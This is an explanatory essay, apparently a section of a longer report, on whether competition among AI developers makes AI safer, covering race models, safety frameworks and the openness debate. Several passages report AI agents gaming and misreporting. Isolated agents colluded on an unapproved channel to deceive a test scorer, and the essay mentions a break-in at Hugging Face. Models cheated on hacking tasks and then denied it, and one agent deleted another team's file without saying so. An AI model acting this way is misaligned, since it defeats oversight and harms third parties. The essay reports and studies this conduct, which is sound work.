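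Shared limits would concentrate power less than the clause would, since no company would have to join another. They would also remove the advantage a developer keeps when it withholds a finished model from the public, because the developer would not have trained the model. The public would still have to wait for whatever the model could have done, including in medicine, but so would the developer.

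The disadvantage, as with a coordinated pause, is that everybody has to join. OpenAI argues that common rules are necessary so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. An agreement among companies might also be illegal without a government's help, for the reasons Felstead gives.

There is some truth in the cynical view that OpenAI has exchanged a promise that could have required it to give up everything for one that requires nothing until all its competitors agree. But the old promise also fits the present race badly. In 2018 it may have been natural to imagine one project pulling ahead of OpenAI. With several companies now close together, the clause might never apply.

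Still, OpenAI could keep the clause in case one careful project does pull ahead, and work for shared limits in the meantime. It could also set a limit for itself today. OpenAI has already published perplexity scores for its models, so it could name the score at which it would stop training until outside evaluators had approved its safeguards. That would need no agreement with competitors and no new law, and outsiders could see whether OpenAI kept to it.

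## Why might more competitors make AI safer?

Many people in the industry, including OpenAI's leaders, have argued that more competitors make AI safer, although OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would remove one competitor if the company ever honored it. Proponents say rival developers limit one another's power, copy one another's precautions, expose one another's mistakes, and give customers and staff alternatives. The evidence that competition limits any one company's power is stronger than the evidence that it makes careless companies careful.

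### Power in many hands

Altman wrote to Musk in June 2015 that the safest future seemed to be one in which AI was widely distributed, and OpenAI's launch that December reflected the same view. *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (Levy, 2015) presented OpenAI's openness as a way to avoid the dystopia some people feared.

The argument starts from the fact that most people don't want to do serious harm. If a criminal uses AI to attack a bank whose own AI is about as good, the bank can find its weak points first, and the police can use AI to trace the attack. If only one group has powerful AI, nobody else can stop that group, and everyone's safety depends on its intentions.

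OpenAI's leaders still make this case. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more of the world could then help build defenses. OpenAI's November statement defended competition on the grounds that it drives progress and gives people choice. Altman had warned on a podcast that a few powerful companies might control AI. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* noted that people took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman has an obvious interest in warning the public about a competitor, but the warning could apply equally well to OpenAI.

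These statements conflate two very different situations: a billion people using a single company's model, and many companies building their own.

| Source of danger | Many users of one company's model | Many independent developers |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal with AI | Users can defend themselves while the company gives them access | Users can defend themselves even if one company cuts them off |
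| The company that runs the model | Users have little power, since the company can change or withdraw the model | Users can switch, and rivals can compete with the company |
| A hidden flaw in the model | Every copy has the flaw | Other models may not have it |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a warning about the last row. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a hacking test. If the agents had been checking one another, some should have objected or raised the alarm, but a large number cooperated. A world with a billion copies of one company's AI could therefore have far fewer than a billion independent checks.

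The best objection to dispersal is that some attacks, such as the release of a new pathogen, succeed before anyone can respond. A million well-meaning people with AI can't stop an outbreak unless they also have vaccines, factories and time. In his April principles, Altman answers that society has to build its defenses together, because "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone".

That is a good reply if the defenses come first. Software defenders had a head start and excellent tools, yet they have still fixed flaws much more slowly than they found them. The argument for dispersal seems most convincing for dangers that develop slowly enough for people to notice and resist, such as a company abusing its position. It also depends on the developers being roughly equal, because ten weak competitors can't do much about one that is far ahead.

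### The race to the top

Anthropic has a different argument for adding a competitor, which Amodei calls a race to the top. A careful company adopts a precaution and shows that it can still sell a leading model. Employees, customers and officials then ask the other companies why they haven't done the same, and refusing becomes embarrassing. The careful company has to be near the frontier, because rivals could otherwise say that caution is easy for a company that has no dangerous models to sell. Amodei told Time that Anthropic wasn't claiming to be the good guy but wanted a field in which "everyone can be the good guy".

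The main evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. In these published policies, developers say what safeguards they will require when a model reaches a given level of danger.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
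| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks, and xAI published a draft, around the deadline set in Seoul |
| July 2025 | The EU published a code of practice that commits its signatories to a safety framework |
| September 2025 | California passed a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish one |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks three and eight months after Anthropic's, when no law required them. That gradual spread is consistent with companies copying Anthropic, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 looks much more like companies meeting a deadline they had promised to governments than simply copying Anthropic. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish frameworks.

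Anthropic can reply that governments got the idea from developers. Amodei had hoped the policy would first put pressure on competitors and later inspire binding rules. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped refine the idea and was one of Anthropic's trustees, wrote in 2023 that voluntary policies would probably never be universal or adequately supervised. He supported them partly because he thought they made effective regulation more likely.

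The race to the top seems most believable when a company tries a precaution, learns whether it is workable, and gives lawmakers something to require of everyone. But most of the pressure on reluctant companies then comes from the government. Once lawmakers have a workable example, they may not need the careful company to keep competing at the frontier.

Developers have also improved frameworks by working together. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February, was the first report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on applying frameworks to one particular kind of risk. It recommends that companies weigh a model's benefits to defenders as well as its dangers, since many hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. The advice is useful, but the companies produced it by cooperating, so it is weak evidence that competition makes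 AI safer.

A more recent example unfolded faster. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the employee-like access that Amodei had promised a month earlier. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Anthropic took a burdensome step and its closest rival followed within about a month, as one would expect in a race to the top. But the White House accord on such evaluators makes government pressure a plausible explanation here too.

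Publishing a framework also doesn't make a company careful. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in 2023 that the name "responsible scaling policy" presupposes that a company can scale responsibly. On his view, a race to the top could lead every company to adopt a reassuring document while continuing to build more dangerous models.

### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

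Critics of Anthropic think its founders did more to start the race than to improve it. They point to Amodei's work at OpenAI, where he co-led the team behind GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Researchers at the time considered a training run large if it used a few dozen chips. Amodei wanted to train a single model on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer.

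The result, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In 2020 the team published a paper describing it, and OpenAI began selling access. Hao reports that DeepMind then gave language models more resources, and that researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 left to found Anthropic. TechCrunch reported that in 2023 Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available and needed to spend $1 billion on it within 18 months.

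The founders' friends and critics describe the departure differently. Fortune (2023) reported that many of those who left OpenAI in 2021 had worked on safety and left because of "cultural and strategic shifts" there. Hao thinks power also mattered. One person who left told her that training costs were rising so quickly that anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock". The group could easily have had both motives.

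Anthropic's defenders say that somebody else would soon have built such models. Hao disputes this, reporting that Google had invented the main technique behind GPT-3, but that Jeff Dean, its head of research, couldn't persuade its leaders to invest heavily until ChatGPT alarmed them. Her evidence supports the critics on GPT-3. It also supports Anthropic on what came later, because OpenAI released ChatGPT after Anthropic's founders had left, while Anthropic was keeping its own chatbot private.

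Another defense is that slower progress would also have been dangerous. If researchers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and a later developer could have used them all at once to make a sudden jump. Christiano judged in hindsight that this effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed. But training large models also increases the demand for chips. Microsoft built more data centers for OpenAI, and Nvidia made more chips to fill them, so early scaling probably replaced some of the spare hardware it used up.

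The criticism seems stronger against the founders' work on GPT-3 than against their decision to start Anthropic. In 2020 few companies were trying to build such models, so one team could change the pace of the whole field. After ChatGPT, Google, Meta and OpenAI would have raced with or without Anthropic. Still, another leading company gives the others more reason to hurry, and Anthropic has to weigh that added pressure against any of its precautions that rivals have copied.

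### More outsiders looking for faults

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models are safer because more people can examine them. With a model's weights, a researcher can study its internal calculations, train it to misbehave, and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the experiment. A researcher with hosted access can only send requests and study the answers, and the company may replace the model before anyone repeats the work. Open weights also help defenders who can't send secrets to another company, such as a bank that wants to check its own software.

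Anyone, including attackers, can examine an open model, whereas a company can correct a fault in a closed model for all users at once. So the case for openness depends partly on how much useful scrutiny closed models can get.

Outside researchers can learn quite a lot about models from records of their behavior, without access to the weights. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks for the security firm Dreadnode and checked all 1,518 records of what they did. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Counting only honest passes, the success rate was 26.1 percent. Anthropic had earlier reported a near-perfect score for one of its models on a similar test without checking for cheating.

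Closed developers can also limit what outsiders publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses part of Anthropic's August report and relies entirely on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic, but when a company has a veto, readers can't know how many critical reviews it has blocked. Under METR's new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto but can still require narrow redactions.

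Competitors can also scrutinize each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, VentureBeat reported, and Anthropic said that "no single research team" could explore all the useful ideas for such tests. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. It also has a motive to exaggerate them, so the tests are most useful when both companies publish their methods. If there were only one frontier developer, no outsider would have equal expertise to test its models.

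### A backup when one company fails

Having several suppliers also protects people when one fails. When Anthropic suspended its two strongest models in June 2026, customers who used only those models lost access, while others could turn to OpenAI or Google.

Suppose a hospital uses two AI suppliers, and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be unavailable at once only 0.01 percent of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if one underlying problem causes all the failures, the hospital will lose both for about 88 hours a year, the same as with one supplier.

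AI companies share many weaknesses. They buy similar chips and use similar training methods, and their models often misbehave in similar ways. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most denied it when asked. In Dreadnode's study, 21 of 22 models cheated under ordinary instructions. Having several suppliers therefore protects well against an outage or one company's bad decision, but much less well against a fault that the usual training methods produce in every company's models.

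### Can people leave a careless developer?

Competition gives people who dislike a developer's safety practices another place to work or another product to buy. There is fairly good evidence that staff use this choice. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor, and so did Sutskever. Skilled researchers are scarce, so losing them harms a company.

But when the most cautious employees leave, the careless company has fewer people inside it to object, and those who leave can start another competitor. Staff also don't always use the threat of leaving to push for caution. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned, and he was soon back in charge. Employees may use such threats to defend their leaders, their colleagues or the value of their shares.

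It is harder to find customers who left a developer because its models were unsafe. Customers notice price and quality, as Altman's response to DeepSeek suggests. Safety is much harder for them to see, and most public information about it comes from the developers, as Faisal notes.

Even a well-informed customer may not care enough about safety, because the harm often falls on somebody else. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents in July, and it couldn't have protected itself by canceling a subscription. People who die in a pandemic are unlikely to have been customers of the company whose model helped cause it. Customer choice encourages safety more effectively when the customer is harmed too, for example when an AI agent deletes a company's files. Businesses that trust agents with important work have a good reason to avoid models that do this, but they need to know which models those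 are.

### Has competition evened out safety?

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing that kind of information. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. The test runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in which the model cheated, and averages the results. Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

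Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model or group | Average rate of cheating |
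|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All of these companies compete for business customers, but the highest of these rates is almost 80 times the lowest. Years of competition have therefore not made the companies similarly safe in this respect, as they should have if competition forced every developer to match the safest one.

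Competition may still have an effect. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete closely, produced the seven models with the lowest rates. Perhaps their rivalry made both more careful, while companies further behind hurried. But OpenAI and Anthropic may also have more money for safety work, or employ more people who care about it. A single set of scores isn't enough to separate these explanations, because nobody can test the models the same companies would have built with fewer competitors.

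The differences within companies make a simple explanation based on competition even harder to defend. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, though Google faced the same rivals with all of them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheats much less than its Opus 5. Training methods and a model's size and age probably explain much of this variation. Customers' reactions to the tracker can't explain any of it, because Gray Swan published the results after the companies had released the models.

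Opus 5.5's exact place near the top is also less certain than the large gap between it and Grok, because Gray Swan's margin of error for Opus runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this suggests that the scores are wrong, but it would be good for a tester without those ties to reproduce them.

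Other tests produce different rankings. When Gray Swan measured how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, Google's newest models were among the strongest. In an earlier check of 40 hacking tasks, NIST, the US standards agency, found that two OpenAI models had looked up solutions online. It found no such cases among the models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those were older models, so OpenAI may have improved since. But in August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the top of Gray Swan's list, had taken unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation.

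Instructions also change the results. When Kouremetis gave the models detailed rules and warned them that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more. A developer could therefore look much better or worse depending on how the tester words the task.

Testers also disagree about how to catch cheating. UK AISI, Britain's institute, has an AI system read each record, and it treats its figures as minimums because that system may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human and AI judges can both be unreliable, and so plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one. This gives a more reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, though an agent might still find one that nobody planted.

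A published ranking could give companies a reason to train for the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better behaved or just taught them to game such measures. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which prevents developers from training on the exact questions, but they can still train on similar scenarios. The two leading companies both acknowledge that safety tests have limits. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the shortcomings of each method OpenAI uses, including fixed tests.

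Repeating the tests on later models would be much more informative about competition than the first results are. If Google's next small model cheats far less, and business customers had been leaving the old one, customers' ability to switch would be a reasonable explanation. If the model improves even though no customers left, Google's embarrassment or better training would be a more likely cause. Researchers would also need to check whether the model improves on tests that Google had no reason to expect.

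## When do more competitors make AI more dangerous?

More competitors make AI more dangerous when finishing first is worth a great deal, skipping precautions saves time, and nobody can hold every developer to the same pace. Researchers have reached roughly this conclusion using several mathematical models of AI races, though they disagree about secrecy and about whether one company can slow the others by slowing down. Evidence from real companies supports part of this conclusion. Developers have said they weakened safety promises because of rivals, but there is less evidence that rivals made them cut safety testing.

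### A race with two teams, and with five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

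A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team builds safe AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it expects to gain ε × se/μ. But its AI is now slightly more dangerous if it does win, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n equal teams, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

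s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but a shortcut improves its chances just as much.

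Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, but a larger group needs a lower level to be safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the danger disappears, while five teams still face a 60 percent chance of disaster. The five teams would have to reduce enmity to 0.2 to be completely safe. In its Charter, OpenAI says it would count another project's success as its own. That amounts to very low enmity, but the formula assumes that every team feels the same way.

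### When knowledge hurts and extra teams help

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table uses their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2. A higher μ means skill matters more relative to shortcuts, which makes the race safer.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
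| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to skip precautions, because it probably can't win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team knows when a rival is close behind and cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Teams that don't know their own capability or their rivals' have neither of these reasons to cut precautions. In 2013 the three researchers thought real AI projects were close to this situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That's less true now that public rankings compare the leading models every few weeks.

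Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), so only weak teams take large risks. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. When e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to about 3 percent with four.

But the benefit disappears as more teams join. The same formulas give 12.5 percent for seven teams and 34 percent for ten, because each added team makes the others less careful. So extra teams help only when there are few of them, skill matters much more than shortcuts, and teams don't much mind losing. The last condition seems unlikely to hold for companies that have sued one another.

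The model assumes that each team chooses its precautions once, that one team wins everything, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release AI models constantly and can react to one another, and their systems can cause serious harm before anyone has won, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

### When a disaster hurts every company

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that companies may keep racing even if a disaster would ruin all of them. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and as more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed.

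When the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate". This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. A simpler explanation could be that they believe their own company is the most careful.

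The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which follows companies from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this race, a catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all of them. Each company therefore suffers from the danger it adds, but it counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, which is a better chance at the commercial prize.

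| Companies | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until three companies raced at that pace. The table also divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies, regardless of their number. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may slow down somewhat as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

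The most useful number is probably 12 percent, which is the chance of catastrophe when three companies choose their own pace, without any rule, and arriving early doesn't help anyone win the prize. So the danger of adding competitors depends heavily on how much being first is worth.

People disagree about whether early AI companies gain a lasting advantage. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that early companies gain a lasting advantage because their users' data improves their models and their best internal models help build the next ones. The advantage from internal models seems to be growing as AI does more AI research. But a company that believes first place is worth a great deal will act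 on that belief even if it is wrong.

Competition can also make companies too slow. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies decide when to release a technology that may be unsafe. Sometimes both rush, especially if their technologies are similar, but sometimes each waits to learn from the other's release whether the product is dangerous. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product, which is possible with hosted access but not with open weights.

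### Can one careful company slow the others?

The Chicago model gives some support for slowing down alone. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. The same researchers find that adding a public project designed to put safety before speed could make private companies more careful, so an extra competitor can sometimes make AI safer.

In Gan's model, when companies start out level and one slows down a little, the others' response depends on how many companies there are. They slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what a losing company keeps, where N is the number of companies. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. For two companies the multiple is zero, so the rival always slows down. For three it is 3, and for five it is 15. A company that pauses alone in a crowded field could therefore make its rivals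 speed up, unless they expect a very large prize from AI.

Companies that can keep adjusting their speed have another way to restrain one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge improves steadily, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, only a careful pace is stable. At levels in between, either pace can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

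*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler version of its race, in which two players each commit to being always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of losing everything is below about 51 percent, both choose to be unsafe. Both are certain to choose safety only if that risk is above about 92 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs, but it is discouraging that a nearly even chance of losing everything might not persuade two self-interested players to be careful.

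Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. They find that hidden capabilities make a careful pace harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so they can't use information to respond to cheating. It is more realistic to assume that companies can respond, so the older result is a poor argument against letting outside evaluators see unreleased models.

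The finding that more commercial competitors usually raise the danger holds up well across these models, even when everyone would share the damage, but the finding that ignorance is safest doesn't. We can't tell from these models whether a monopoly would be better overall, because they include accidents but not what a company might do to the public after it wins.

### The case against giving everyone AI

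In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander argued against OpenAI's founding plan on the grounds that publishing powerful AI maximizes the number of people who might misuse or mishandle it. Hassabis sent the post to Musk a few weeks later.

Altman and Musk had told the journalist Steven Levy that many good people with AI would stop the occasional "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought they should worry instead about Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. He imagined a race between Dr. Amoral and Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral has an advantage because testing takes time. Dr. Good can win only by attracting the best researchers and getting far ahead. If Dr. Good then publishes the work, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing. Alexander wrote that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the speed of AI research.

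The argument depends on a fast takeoff and on AI that is hard to control. Alexander accepted that if AI improved slowly and did what people told it, OpenAI's plan would make sense, because the main question would be who owned the AI. He thought publishing everything risked human extinction to prevent a smaller harm.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) explains in more detail how a lead helps a developer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only differences in computing power and data keep them apart, so the race becomes closer. Suppose a developer finishes a powerful AI and then needs six months to build and test its controls. With a one-year lead, it can do that work and still be first, but with a one-month lead, it has to skip the work or let somebody less careful overtake it. A developer with a short lead has the same problem if the controls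 make its AI slower, say by a factor of a hundred.

An agreement among the developers could solve this, but a larger group finds it harder to agree. It is also more likely to include a developer willing to go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom adds that attack may be much easier than defense. Engineering a destructive organism could become cheap, while protecting the world from it could be extremely expensive. If each of ten groups had an independent 1 percent chance of releasing such an organism in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 percent. With a hundred groups, it would be about 63 percent. The risk would remain even if most of the groups meant well, because any one of them could release an organism by accident.

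Bostrom is also skeptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. Openness encourages developers to copy the same code, so their AIs may share the same flaw. Even if the AIs did restrain one another, they might not do so in a way that benefits people. He points out that competition among early humans did little for the other human-like species around them.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied this reasoning to OpenAI. Contrary to the idea of a race to the top, it argued that even a careful close competitor would make DeepMind more dangerous, and that OpenAI's published research would help create more competitors.

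### What the case for openness gets right

Bostrom judges different kinds of openness separately. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, and that developers should usually be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Outsiders may also be better at finding dangers, because people who build an AI can fool themselves about its safety more easily than about its abilities. He mainly objects to publishing the science and code of very advanced systems, and he accepts that early openness does much less harm.

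A developer could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever planned in 2016. But Bostrom notes that such a plan gives up one of the best reasons for openness. If a company can close whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI later.

Alexander's argument has aged less well in another respect. Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need. The objection was good because Dr. Amoral needs a data center as well as the plans. Alexander has since accepted a version of it, explaining in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them run a leading laboratory. Someone who downloads a model's weights today can use the model but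 can't easily build a better one.

He is now neutral on open weights. He still expects criminals to misuse them, but he thinks governments will react to small attacks before large ones become possible. He reasons that before AI can make a biological attack a thousand times deadlier, it will make one twice as deadly, which might mean two deaths instead of one. But he admits that such attacks are rare and AI improves fast. There might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one becomes possible.

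The strongest reply to both writers is that a single winner would be dangerous. The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, reviewing the debate in *Clopen AI* (2016), wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Alexander answered that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. He argued that if an AI could defeat an army before officials noticed, the world would be in exactly the fast takeoff that makes publishing dangerous.

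This answer shows that openness might fail in a fast takeoff, but not that a secretive winner would be safe. Alexander went on to write that Google taking over the world wouldn't be on the same scale as extinction. That's true if the two outcomes are equally likely. But if unaccountable rule is much more likely than extinction and could last forever, it deserves far more weight than he gave it. The winner could also be a government, and then there may be nobody to break it up.

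Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits, but thinks this depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, openness favors whoever already has money and chips. If a few ideas are missing, openness could help a tiny group get ahead of everyone, because each published idea reduces the advantage of larger groups. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding any one idea in a given period, and ten researchers together have a 65 percent chance. If three ideas are missing, the ten are about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all of them. If others have published two of the three, the ten are only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one.

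He also distinguishes coordination from monopoly. People could create a single authority that can stop a dangerous race, while many of them still have a say in its decisions. This seems like the right aim, though it is much easier to describe than to build. In the meantime, companies could own shares in one another or pledge to share the benefits, so that they would lose less if a competitor won. In the 2013 model, that would reduce enmity without reducing the number of teams.

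### Did rivals cause OpenAI to test less?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester called this "reckless".

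*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had eight sources, which is good evidence that testing got shorter but much weaker evidence about why. OpenAI was competing hard with Google, Meta and xAI at the time, which may have shortened testing, but other changes could also explain it. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, while later models came out more often and some changed less. OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests, which take less time.

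Automation doesn't explain everything, because the sources also described less thorough testing and fewer resources for reducing risks. Some researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Competition is probably part of the explanation. The evidence for that would be much stronger if OpenAI had learned of a rival's plans, chosen an earlier launch date, and cut tests to meet it than it is from the timing alone.

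OpenAI wrote that month that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this policy. They had reason to, since a company can be more protective than a very careless rival and still be unsafe. The policy allows OpenAI to lower its requirements, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has done so.

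### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest evidence that competition changed a safety commitment comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a dangerous level unless it could be sure the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Firstpost, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

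The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the reason in more detail. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Alexander made a very similar argument about Dr. Amoral. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

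Anthropic's explanation comes directly from the people who made the decision, and no one has similar testimony about OpenAI's testing. But a company has an obvious reason to blame its rivals when it gives up a burdensome promise. Anthropic also cited a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety. Weakening the promise didn't necessarily weaken its precautions, and the new policy added regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

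Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because it expected a race with careless developers, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind one of them. Similarly, in the models, a team cuts its precautions because of what it expects the others to do. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a company can't disprove fears about its future behavior just by being careful now.

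AI companies can slow down briefly without regulation, but they may well need it for longer delays. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down without regulation. Later in 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic held up some of their own training for days or weeks without waiting for a law.

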